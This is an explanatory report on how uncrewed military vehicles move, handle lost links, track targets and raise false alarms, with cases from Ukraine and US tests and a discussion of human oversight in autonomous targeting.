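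Engineers can test such a checker thoroughly even if they cannot test the planner. It works best for rules about one action at one moment, such as "Do not cross this line". It would allow the three aircraft to leave the coast road, because each was allowed to fly home, and it would allow an aircraft to follow the wrong truck at a lawful distance. To catch the departure, the checker would need a rule about the group, such as always keeping one aircraft on station. To catch the wrong truck, it would have to identify the one the officer meant, so the plan should show the officer a picture of the chosen truck before the aircraft starts to follow it.

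## Moving, carrying and returning

Uncrewed vehicles spend most of their working time moving. The names for different kinds of movement overlap, but the kinds are easiest to tell apart by what ends each one.

| Behaviour | What the vehicle does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a point | Travels to one place by any permitted path | Arrival |
| Follow a route | Keeps to a line that a person has drawn | The end of the line |
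| Follow a leader | Keeps a set distance and direction from a moving vehicle or person | A new command, or the loss of the leader |
| Loiter | Repeats a circle, figure of eight or racetrack at a chosen place | A command, a time limit or low fuel |
| Hold | Keeps its present position, or its present course | A command, a time limit or low fuel |
| Stay inside an area | Moves freely but does not cross a boundary | The end of the task that the limit applies to |
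| Deliver a load | Travels to a place and releases what it carries | The release |
| Return to base | Travels to a recovery point and lands or parks | Landing or parking |

A vehicle ordered to go to a point chooses its own path, whereas an order to follow a route sets the path for it. If engineers have cleared one track through a minefield, a vehicle ordered to go to the far end may cut across the mines without breaking any instruction, while one ordered to follow the track will stay on it.

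"Hold" is the most confusing of these words. The supplier Autonodyne has a behaviour called Hold Current/Commanded, which keeps an aircraft's speed, heading and altitude the same indefinitely, so it flies away in a straight line. The company also describes Loiter as "Hold Over There", which keeps the aircraft in one place. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, Hold means stopping or circling. An aircraft five kilometres from a border and heading towards it at 100 kilometres an hour will cross it in three minutes if Hold means keeping the same heading and speed, but will not cross it if Hold means stopping or circling.

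An instruction to stay inside an area limits where a vehicle can go without giving it a destination. Engineers often implement this limit as a geofence, a boundary in software. The simplest version in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* is a cylinder around the home position, and crossing it triggers a preset action. The vehicle is already outside by then, so the planner needs to allow a margin. An aircraft flying at speed *v* and banked at angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius *r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a 45-degree bank, the turning radius is about 40 metres for a small drone flying at 20 metres per second and about four kilometres for a jet at 200 metres per second.

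Delivery requires a vehicle to release its load as well as carry it, and the release may be hard to undo. Autonodyne's Deliver behaviour computes a path, makes a precision landing and releases the load, but the company's description doesn't mention checking who is there to receive it. Returning to base also requires more than reaching a fixed point, because the base must be usable when the vehicle arrives and may have moved if it is a ship.

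### Position, path, obstacles

All these behaviours use much the same loop:

1. The vehicle estimates its position, usually by satellite navigation, with motion sensors or cameras filling the gaps.
2. A planner compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. The designers decide what counts as a cost, such as distance, energy or time in the open.
3. Sensors check the path for obstacles, and the software bends the path around them into a curve that the vehicle can physically follow.
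4. The vehicle moves a short way, compares its position with the plan, and repeats the process.

The later steps depend on the first. An uncorrected heading error of one degree will put an aircraft about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. Satellite navigation normally corrects such errors, which is why opponents interfere with it. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) distinguishes jamming, which drowns the satellite signals in noise so that the receiver cannot work out its position, from spoofing, which sends imitation signals that produce a false position.

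Jamming is easy to detect, and a designer can specify what the vehicle does when the signal disappears. A successful spoof may set off no alarm, and the loop then steers the vehicle accurately towards the wrong place. A geofence does not prevent this, because the software compares the boundary with the false position, so the vehicle can be over another country while its records show it inside the permitted area.

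### On the ground

Planning a route is harder on the ground than in the air, most of which can be treated as empty. Planning software for a ground vehicle has to work out whether the surface will bear the vehicle's weight, whether a puddle is shallow, and whether a dark shape ahead is tall grass or a wall. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. The ground vehicle's main advantage is that it can stop while the software or a person finds an answer, although stopping is dangerous under fire.

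Ukraine's "Lava" regiment used two uncrewed ground vehicles to prepare and complete a 20-kilometre supply run, according to its account in *93% of route without operator*, from the news site Censor.NET. The first vehicle drove the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model. The second vehicle then carried supplies along the route using the model and its cameras, which picked out the road, its edges and any obstacles. An operator drove 1.4 kilometres of the route. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes the trip as free of operator intervention, but the regiment's figure of 93% is more believable. This method requires scanning the route in advance, and shelling of the road makes the scan out of date.

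The regiment said this was the first mission of its kind in combat. If so, people drove most of Ukraine's other ground robots by remote control, and the large totals below are better evidence of uncrewed transport than of autonomy.

### Supplies and wounded soldiers

Small attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so Ukrainian brigades send ground robots over the last few kilometres. The Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Censor.NET's *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026). It counted a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Another ministry statement, in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), gives a typical load of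 200 to 300 kilograms and says the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 vehicles that year.

The counts come from military software that logs successful missions. Units earn points for these missions and can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to record every success. The totals don't show how many robots failed to arrive.

Individual units also report large changes, according to figures collected in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. About 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation. Lava, another unit, says robots make up to 90% of its deliveries.

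Evacuation is rarer, and the figures are harder to reconcile. The 3rd Assault Brigade reported using robots for all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News puts robots' share of all Ukrainian medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. The brigade may be very unusual, or the national figure may include later transfers far from the front. *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot* (Hubina, 2025) relays the brigade's report that it moved a wounded soldier over a 12-kilometre route on a converted supply robot. Bidochko cites the case of a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots failed to reach him before a seventh brought him out alive on a 64-kilometre mission.

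Losing six machines to save one person is easy to defend, but the losses are a serious drain. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* relays commanders' comments to the Associated Press that the vehicles are slow, cross open ground and make easy targets. One platoon commander found the cost significant when three or four robots were lost in a week. He also acknowledged that wounded soldiers do not always agree to ride. Evacuation therefore requires consent, which a supply run does not, and someone must decide what happens if the patient is unconscious.

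Figures for enemy losses are even less certain. Ukraine claimed to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's separate tally for the whole period since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). A hit doesn't always destroy a robot, which may explain part of the gap.

### When the link fails

The US Federal Aviation Administration describes a control link as having an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that carries the aircraft's status back. If only the uplink fails, the crew can watch the aircraft but cannot direct it. They may still be able to send commands if only the downlink fails, but they can't see the effect.

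Lost-link behaviour usually starts with a timer. In PX4, the operator sets how long the link must be lost before the vehicle reacts. If that time is too short, briefly losing the signal behind a hill can trigger the response. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that, by default, most failsafes then put the vehicle into Hold for a set period, which gives the user time to notice and override the response. The aircraft may then climb, which can restore a direct line to the radio mast, or take a different route. After that it returns, lands, deliberately ends the flight, or carries on with its task.

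PX4's menu also includes "disarm", which stops the motors. An officer could easily misread it as a command to make a weapon safe.

Each choice carries risks, and they depend on what is below and beside the vehicle:

| Choice | Risk near civilians | Risk near a border |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Circles above the same people until fuel runs low | Wind or a false position may carry it across |
| Climb | May enter the path of other aircraft | Appears on a neighbour's radar, perhaps as an attacker |
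| Reroute | Passes over homes that nobody considered beforehand | The clear detour may be on the wrong side |
| Return | Brings a faulty or armed vehicle back over friendly towns | The direct line home may cut across foreign territory |
| Land at once | May come down on a road, with a load that strangers can reach | May leave the vehicle in a neighbour's hands |
| Continue | Nobody can call it off if people enter the area | Nobody can correct its course |

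DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, part of the drone maker's manual, warns that a vehicle set to hold after losing its data link will stay there until a low battery triggers the next response, so holding only postpones the decision. The manual also notes that many local laws require a return instead. When several faults occur at once, PX4 carries out the more severe action, so landing takes priority over returning. Severity here means how drastically an action interrupts the flight, and the ranking does not account for what is on the ground below.

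Civil aviation handles lost links by sharing the aircraft's planned response with those who need it. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* requires a lost-link procedure to include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications arrangements and planned points for ending the flight. Crews load the procedure with the flight plan, and the aircraft may transmit code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link, according to FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016). Controllers can then move other aircraft out of its path.

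That arrangement suits an airspace where losing the link is a rare fault and everyone else is trying to help. In a war, an opponent may cut the link every day. If every vehicle went home whenever it lost its link, one jammer could cancel a whole fleet's missions, so commanders have a strong reason to choose "continue". A ground robot may have no good option. In another case that Bidochko cites, near Pokrovsk in March 2026, an attack drone hit a robot on a 12-hour mission to collect a casualty, and the robot briefly lost communications. The soldier survived. If the link had stayed down with him aboard, waiting would have left him in the open, while driving on would have meant crossing mined ground with nobody watching the road.

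### Is movement the harmless part?

Movement behaviours need scrutiny before approval, as weapons do, because a heavy machine can hurt people by being in the wrong place. They do avoid the hardest problem in the law of attack, since moving does not require software to judge who is a combatant.

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a plan to fly drones alongside crewed fighters. One crashed in the California desert in April 2026. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed after six weeks with new software. The autopilot handles basic flying and is separate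 from the mission software that chooses manoeuvres, so even an approved behaviour such as "go to a point" can be unsafe if the autopilot is faulty.

Border crossings have had larger consequences. In March 2026, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia's Baltic ports, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, where nobody was hurt, and another exploded in Latvia (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). After more drones entered Latvia on 7 May, the country's defence minister and prime minister resigned. On the night before 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, NATO scrambled jets, and people in three countries received warnings to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

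Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace during the year and that six of them had crashed (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). He said mistakes in the drones' settings, technical faults and Russian air defences could have been causes. He argued that the crossings were unintentional, since thousands of drones had attacked targets nearby and few had strayed. This is good evidence against a planned Ukrainian route through Estonia, but it doesn't show whether Russia steered the drones there, as Lithuania's foreign minister has claimed, or whether jamming meant to protect the ports sent them off course.

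These cases show that when an armed vehicle carries on with a navigation fault and nobody corrects it, the fault determines where the explosives go. None is a confirmed lost-link case, and some long-range attack drones may have no operator in contact for most of the flight.

If the coast-road aircraft continued after losing contact, it would be less dangerous, because only the officer could release its weapon. But it would still be carrying that weapon over people with nobody able to redirect it. An explosive drone sent to fixed coordinates attacks by travelling there. "Go to a point" and "strike a point" can use the same navigation software, and if the link fails, nobody can carry out the duty to cancel the attack when a bus stops beside the target. Delivery can similarly be part of an attack. By Bidochko's account, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat delivered a ground robot armed with a machine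 gun to shore in July 2026, and the robot then engaged targets.

### The turn that nobody expected

Unlike a navigation fault or a crash, a movement that looks wrong may be right. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) discusses what an operator should do in that case. Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. He compared supervising its software, which he calls an agent, to handling a dog.

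On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had the simple task of flying at a given altitude and airspeed inside an area on a map, deciding for itself which way to turn to stay there. A human pilot would manage this with common sense, and a conventional autopilot would follow rules written in advance. The software made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He stepped in and ordered a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might cause a mid-air collision. He reports no collision. Search dates his test flying to the autumn of 2025, while General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) dates the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission to February 2026, so the two accounts may concern different tests.

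Pilots usually treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction. Search argues that this habit doesn't suit trained software, because the reason for buying an agent is that it may find a solution its operator did not foresee. He therefore wants operators to recognise behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". In his example, a patrol area loses one corner. A person would adjust the route slightly, but the agent's range of possible solutions grows enormously, and it may cut across the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the new boundary.

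Search proposes a manual for supervising agents that would apply to any aircraft with the same control software. It would class tasks by how hard they are for the agent. Software trained on close air support in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape, though a human would expect the opposite. The manual would express the risk as a probability, with simulators used to map how reliable the agent is at each task, and it would rate a task as harder when the operator has little attention to spare. Combat crews would have the final say on the categories. Search considers simply telling crews to "expect the unexpected" too vague to be useful, and he thinks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such fine detail.

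Classing tasks by their difficulty for the agent is a good idea, and the inappropriate turn supports it, because staying inside a box was evidently harder than it sounds. The flight supports his other point less well. The turn was unexpected and wrong, and Search took over, as the old habit recommends. His examples of surprises that turn out to be correct are hypothetical. Even the cut corner is correct only if the purpose was to cover ground. If the commander wanted the boundary watched, the agent has skipped part of the job.

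Small error rates also add up over a patrol and take many trials to verify. If an agent makes a bad turn once in 1,000 turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a patrol of 200 turns is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need roughly 3,000 turns without an error. A simulator can supply those quickly, but as Search acknowledges, simulated sensor data may differ from what the aircraft receives in combat, and a software update can introduce a new fault.

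### What scripts are good for

A fixed script lets other people plan. Air traffic controllers can move airliners out of the way because they know where a lost-link aircraft will go, and they can treat any departure from that route as a further problem. An officer who approves a script also knows what they have approved. But an enemy who learns the route home can wait beside it, and a script may be useless in a situation its author did not foresee. The April crash also showed that conventional flight software can contain serious errors.

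Search's own argument suggests when an agent's behaviour should be scripted. It relies on an operator judging each surprise on its merits, which requires a working link and enough attention to notice the surprise. After the link fails, nobody can make that judgement, so lost-link behaviour is the strongest case for a script. There is also a strong case for scripting boundaries that protect other people. Inside those boundaries, with an operator watching, the agent can have more freedom to find its own way.

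### What the commander fixes

| Limit | What the commander fixes beforehand | What the vehicle settles |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The boundary, its safety margin and any closed places inside it | Where to be within the area |
| Time | How long to stay and when permission ends | When to leave, given wind and fuel |
| Height | The lowest and highest permitted altitude | The altitude between them |
| Recovery point | The base, a reserve and the route to each | The path within that route, and whether the base is still within reach |

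The commander also has to rank these limits, because they can conflict. A lost-link procedure may call for a climb above the height limit. Permission to be in the area may run out while the aircraft is still circling until the link comes back. If the army closes the home airfield after the link has failed, the aircraft cannot receive that information. It will fly to the reserve airfield only if someone has given it a test it can carry out alone, such as looking for a signal from the runway.

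## Searching, observing and tracking

When software over the coast road reports that it has "found" a truck, it may have picked out a warm shape, recognised a truck, or matched the truck to the crew's description. An officer needs to know which, because each supports a different decision. In this section, the terms have these meanings:

| Behaviour | Meaning | What it adds on the road |
|---|---|---|
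| Search | Look through an area for something that may not be there | The camera has covered kilometres 1 to 8 |
| Detect | Notice that an object is present | There is something warm at kilometre 5 |
| Classify | Assign the object to a category | It is a truck |
| Identify | Establish its exact type, its owner or which individual object it is | It is the truck that left a depot this morning |
| Observe | Keep a sensor on one object or place | It has stopped, and two people are unloading sacks |
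| Monitor | Check a place over time for counts or changes | It is the fourteenth vehicle to cross the bridge today |
| Track | Keep estimating where the same object is as it moves | It is now 600 metres further north, doing 50 kilometres an hour |

Searching, observing and tracking can happen in different orders. For example, software can track a warm shape for an hour and give the crew its exact path, but the crew may still not know what it is.

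"Identify" is the word most likely to cause confusion because it can mean determining a vehicle's model, which side it belongs to, or which particular vehicle it is. None of these establishes that an attack would be lawful, since an army's vehicles include ambulances, which are generally protected from attack. Identification also requires roughly six times as much detail across the object as detection does, according to an old rule of thumb for human observers. An aircraft that can detect a truck from six kilometres away may therefore have to come within one kilometre to identify it with the same camera.

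Crews can easily mistake a search that finds nothing for proof that nothing was there. An aircraft flying back and forth along 20 kilometres of road at 100 kilometres an hour passes each end only once every 24 minutes, and many trucks could turn off the road in that time. The crew therefore needs a record of where and when the camera looked, as well as what it found.

Autonodyne's list of behaviours has no separate entries for detection, classification or identification. The company's Track behaviour uses either the vehicle's own tracking system or Autonodyne's image software, and moves the vehicle as needed to keep the target in view. A planner who selects Track therefore also relies on whichever recognition software comes with it.

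### How a tracker follows a truck

Each camera picture produces a new set of detections, but these don't identify which truck in one picture is the same truck in the next. A tracker links them by repeating three steps. Suppose a truck passes the zero mark on a road at 15 metres per second, and detections arrive once a second.

1. **Predict.** The tracker multiplies the speed by the time and expects the truck at 15 metres.
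2. **Match.** The next picture contains detections at 18 metres and 70 metres. The tracker discards anything too far from its prediction and takes the one at 18.
3. **Correct.** The three-metre gap may mean that the truck has sped up or that the camera's measurement is slightly off, so the tracker moves its estimate only part of the way.

The correction follows a simple formula:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (detection − prediction)

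With *K* at 0.5, the new estimate is 16.5 metres. The tracker also adjusts the speed by a smaller share of the gap. If that share is 0.2, the speed becomes 15.6 metres per second and the next prediction is 32.1 metres.

In a Kalman filter, the standard method for this, the software calculates *K* from the uncertainty of the prediction, *σ*ₚ, and that of the detection, *σ*_d:

*K* = *σ*ₚ² / (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*_d²)

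If the prediction and the detection are equally uncertain, *K* is 0.5. If the detection's typical error is three times the prediction's, *K* falls to 0.1 and the detection barely changes the estimate. When the truck goes behind trees there are no detections, so the tracker uses predictions alone. Its uncertainty grows every second, so it accepts matches further from the predicted position. This helps it find the truck again on the other side, but also makes it more likely to mistake a different truck for the original.

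A tracker can swap the labels of two vehicles that meet out of sight. Suppose the crew has cleared truck B, which is carrying farm workers, and is following truck A. A is 10 metres behind B when both disappear behind trees, with A doing 14 metres per second and B doing 12. They are hidden for ten seconds, so the tracker predicts that A will come out 10 metres ahead of B. But the road is too narrow for overtaking. Both trucks average 13 metres per second and come out in their original order, so the tracker labels the leading truck A when it is actually B.

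| | Predicted position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 140 m | 130 m |
| Truck B | 130 m | 140 m |

The tracker finds trucks at exactly the two places it predicted but swaps their labels. Nothing in its numbers indicates an error. The aircraft is now following the farm workers, and its log attributes A's whole history to them.

Designers can reduce such swaps by having the software compare colour and shape, or keep both possible matches open until later pictures show which is correct. Neither method helps much with two trucks of the same model at night. A safer rule is that whenever two vehicles being tracked meet out of sight, their identifications lapse until someone identifies them again. The crew can set that rule before take-off, along with how long the software keeps a lost track before dropping it.

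### One alarm in three

Detection errors depend on the surroundings as well as the software. For example, an aircraft's camera might pass over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. If the detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it will produce about 20 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct detections.

- It flags 9.5 of the 10 military vehicles, averaged over many such flights.
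- It also flags 19.8 of the 990 harmless objects.
- Of 29.3 alarms in all, 9.5 are right, which is 32%, or about one in three.

The detector performs well on both measures, but there are 99 harmless objects for every military one, so its small error rate still produces more false alarms than true ones. The proportion of objects in the area that are military is called the base rate. Fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct if only one object in 1,000 were military, compared with 98% if half were. The share of correct alarms on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to the share on a road full of farm traffic.

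A second check can help a great deal or hardly at all. The rows below continue the invented example:

| Check on the 29.3 alarms | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Independent second look with the same error rates | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Second look that repeats three-quarters of the false alarms | 9.0 | 14.9 | 38% |
| Officer who accepts 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 8.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
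| The same officer, approving half of all alarms without looking | 9.0 | 10.9 | 45% |

A second look is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If software mistakes a tractor with a long boom for a gun, it will probably make the same mistake in the next picture, because the boom is still there. A view from another side, a radar or a person who has not seen the software's answer is more likely to catch the error. Once an officer sees a red box marked "artillery", their opinion is no longer fully independent of the software's answer.

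Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically, and faster operations leave less time for checking. A heavy flow of information adds to the pressure. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army officer who now runs a company in this field, told Shephard Media that radio reports from several people were already confusing and that data from new systems had made the confusion worse. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable.

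Checking alarms also doesn't find the vehicles that the detector missed, since nobody looks at those pictures. That may be acceptable before an attack, where a false alarm can kill civilians, but it is less so in a search for buried mines, where a missed mine can kill someone.

### The mine-detecting robot of 2005

In 2008, *From the laboratory to the soldier* reported that a robot had found and marked landmines with very little human involvement. This appears to be the test of 20 to 28 October 2005 that Walton, Bruemmer and colleagues describe in detail in *Developing an Intelligent and Integrated Unmanned Ground Vehicle System*. Although the test is old, few accounts of an uncrewed search give as many checkable figures.

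Army testers buried six dummy anti-tank mines, 15 to 20 centimetres deep, along 50 metres of dirt road at the Idaho National Laboratory. An operator placed the robot at the start, set the height of its metal detector and started the behaviour. The robot, which had no camera, drove down the road by itself, sweeping the detector from side to side, spraying the position of each mine and marking the edges of a lane one metre wide. It sprayed water instead of dye, because dye from earlier runs would have confused the results, and people walking behind it put poker chips on the wet spots. It made 16 runs on a clear road and 10 around obstacles.

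The robot found 124 of 131 mines, or 95%. On the clear runs, its marks were on average 12.7 centimetres from the mine's centre, which is close enough to be on top of the mine, although the worst was 39 centimetres off. A run took 5.75 minutes on average, compared with about 24 minutes for a soldier in training. The paper doesn't explain how the soldier's time was measured, and a trainee is a weak basis for comparison.

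Some of the figures do not quite agree. Six mines on each of 26 runs should give 156 chances to detect one, not the 131 reported. The table for the clear runs includes all 96 of their chances, so the missing 25 must belong to the runs with obstacles, perhaps because the robot's lane curved past some of the mines. The text attributes three misses to sharp turns around obstacles, but the table allows for at most two misses on those runs. The summary also says that every mine the robot detected appeared on the operator's screen, while the results section reports that one did not.

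The paper calls the misses "tactics related, not platform related", which is generous because two came from a badly set sensor height and two from a low sensor battery. For anyone walking down the lane, the chance that the robot finds every mine matters more than the chance that it finds a given mine. If a robot finds each mine with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it finds all six with a probability of 0.95⁶, or 74%. In the test, the robot missed at least one mine on four of the 16 clear runs.

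The single false alarm was a real mine that the robot reported twice. Walton and colleagues calculate a false-detection rate of 1% from this, but that is a share of the robot's reports, whereas the 2% in the invented example is a share of harmless objects. They mention no scrap metal buried along the road, and an old battlefield is full of it, so the test is little evidence of how many false alarms the robot would raise there.

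Later claims varied in strength. The 2008 paper says the robot reduces search time and improves accuracy, while Bremmer and Few, in *Intelligent Robotic Behaviors for Landmine Detection and Marking*, say only that it "may be able to" do so. The cautious version fits the evidence better. The laboratory's *Semi autonomous mine detection system* then reported good results with anti-personnel mines too, in what it called limited field testing. It concluded that no substantial technical barriers stood in the way of rapid deployment, which is a lot to conclude from limited tests.

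### Scouting with four converted M113s

In 2019 the US Army tested four old M113 armoured personnel carriers, which it had converted to drive without a crew, against a simulated enemy. Fox News reported that the vehicles scouted, called for indirect fire, and attacked targets when people directed them to. Their operators sat behind cover in two converted Bradley fighting vehicles. *Army demos prototype manned fighting vehicle teamed with robotic combat vehicle platoon* (Aliotta, 2019), an official account of a demonstration in Michigan, probably describes the same test, but it does not mention any call for fire.

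A call for fire is a request to artillery or mortars that gives a target's position and description. Making one requires noticing the target, working out its position and deciding to send the request. Neither account specifies which of these steps the software carried out. Crews were controlling the vehicles, so they probably did most of this work.

Soldiers used the same type of vehicle for a month at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. By then the emphasis was on scouting by small units, according to the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*. In *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020), Richard Coffman, the general in charge, called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional" but gave no detection rate. Crews could control the vehicles from up to 2,000 metres away but struggled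 in dense forest, which seriously limits the vehicles' use for scouting.

Coffman gave more detail in Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. Software that helped recognise targets worked when the vehicle was stationary, but the Army still had to work out how to use it on the move and how to pass the result to the gunner. Movement makes recognition harder because the whole picture shifts, and the software has to separate the vehicle's motion from the target's. Both tests are historical evidence about early prototypes and are of little use for judging what newer software can do.

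### Reconnaissance in 2026

Aided target recognition, where software points out possible targets to a person, was still being tested six years later. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reported that a US Army research centre had tried it with an operational unit and adapted it with the soldiers' help, but that a live flight test in Arizona was still to come. The Army trains the software on images from many environments to find camouflaged targets, but the report gives no error rates.

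Human operators do much of the surveillance in Ukraine. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* describes remotely piloted surveillance and attack drones over a "kill zone" about 20 miles deep. Other armies are buying more surveillance aircraft. Britain ordered long-endurance drones in a deal worth up to £400 million, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield*. The announcement covers their cameras and endurance but contains little about autonomy.

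张 and 陈 (2026) go much further in *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper. They claim that reconnaissance drones can plan their own routes, classify targets and judge how threatening they are. They also cite unnamed foreign media on a Russian strike in June 2026 in which a drone located aircraft at a Ukrainian airfield and guided fire onto them within tens of seconds. They do not explain how much of this a person did, so the article is better evidence of the Chinese military's interests than of what drones can do alone.

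Researchers are also trying to predict what the objects they track will do. In *MR-TGN*, Brammanayagam and Muniraj (2026) use the movements of several aircraft to estimate, as early as possible, each one's role and the whole team's goal. They report better predictions than competing methods in air-combat scenarios. Such predictions are harder to check than classifications, because a person can confirm from a picture that an object is a truck, but not what a formation intends, and the formation may turn back.

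### When a track becomes part of an attack

The track of a truck can be stored in an archive or used to guide a missile. When it guides a missile, it is part of the attack, even if another aircraft fires the missile. If the tracker confuses the target with a truck carrying farm workers while both are behind trees, the missile hits the farm workers, however carefully an officer chose the target. Whoever runs the tracker must therefore be able to warn the firing crew as soon as the track becomes doubtful, or nobody can carry out the duty to call off a mistaken attack.

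Some uses of observation fall between keeping records and guiding missiles. Autonodyne's Target Grid produces "Category 1" coordinates, the most precise grade, for any chosen point. Surveyors might want that precision, but it is more than anyone needs to know that a truck is on the road. The US Army has been open about the connection between observation and targeting. *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* (Lafontaine, 2019) describes a research project that aimed to have robots continuously build a shared picture of the enemy to speed up soldiers' targeting.

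A ranked list is the hardest case. Suppose the detector has raised 29 alarms, and an officer has time to examine only five before the vehicles reach a town. The software ranks the alarms, and the officer examines the top five and approves two attacks. A human made both decisions, but the ranking determined which 24 alarms nobody examined. If an attacker can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, the law of armed conflict requires the choice expected to endanger civilians least. A list that ranks vehicles by military value alone may put the target that is safer for civilians in sixth place, where the officer never sees it.

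When a drone can attack without a person acting on its ranking of targets, the ranking determines what it attacks. In January 2026, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a Swedish drone on a test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. On a reconnaissance drone, the same ranking would have been only a suggestion. In Autonodyne's Strike, the vehicle similarly loiters, searches for targets and attacks one when it finds it. A search in Strike therefore needs a much stricter limit on false alarms than a search in a rescue.

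One view is that only selecting and attacking targets requires special rules. The definition in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) covers weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Prompt Media draws a similar line for Lavender and The Gospel, tools that the Israeli military reportedly used to list people and places in Gaza as possible targets. It warns against automatically confusing such tools with weapons that can decide on and carry out attacks without human intervention.

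There are good reasons for keeping the boundary there. Tracking software also finds sailors in the water, and a rule covering every military camera would be enormous and hard to enforce. A person still decides whether to attack, and existing law already binds that person. States are also unlikely to agree on rules for everything that supplies information to a weapon if they cannot agree on binding rules for weapons that attack by themselves. At a UN review conference in November 2026, they agreed to continue work on a possible instrument until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

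But a person's decision can only be as good as the choices and information they are given. The hypothetical officer who approved half the alarms without looking still formally made every decision, yet more than half of the approved alarms were false. The ranking had also removed most of the choices before the officer arrived. Neither case would break a rule that applies only at the moment of attack. Human Rights Watch and its partners are aware of this problem. Prompt Media reports that they also warned about the use of AI to gather intelligence and identify targets.

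The narrow boundary makes sense for a treaty, because a prohibition must be clear about what it bans, but it is too narrow for the orders that govern a mission. If a track or a list will determine which targets an officer considers, or where a weapon goes, the commander should set conditions for its use beforehand. These would include how old an identification may be, what causes it to lapse, and which criteria rank one vehicle above another. The officer should also be able to see what the list left out. For the truck on the coast road, a meeting behind the trees would cancel its identification, and nobody could use the track for an attack until a person had looked at the truck again.

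## Engaging a target

Suppose the officer looks again at the truck on the coast road, sees that it is now towing a rocket launcher, and orders an attack. Engaging a target involves at least five decisions, and a different person or program may make each one.

| Decision | On the coast road |
|---|---|
| Choosing a class of target, an area and a period | Rocket launchers, on this stretch of road, until four o'clock |
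| Choosing the individual target | This launcher |
| Releasing the weapon | Fire now |
| Guiding it | Follow the launcher round the bend |
| Breaking off | Stop, because a bus has pulled up beside it |

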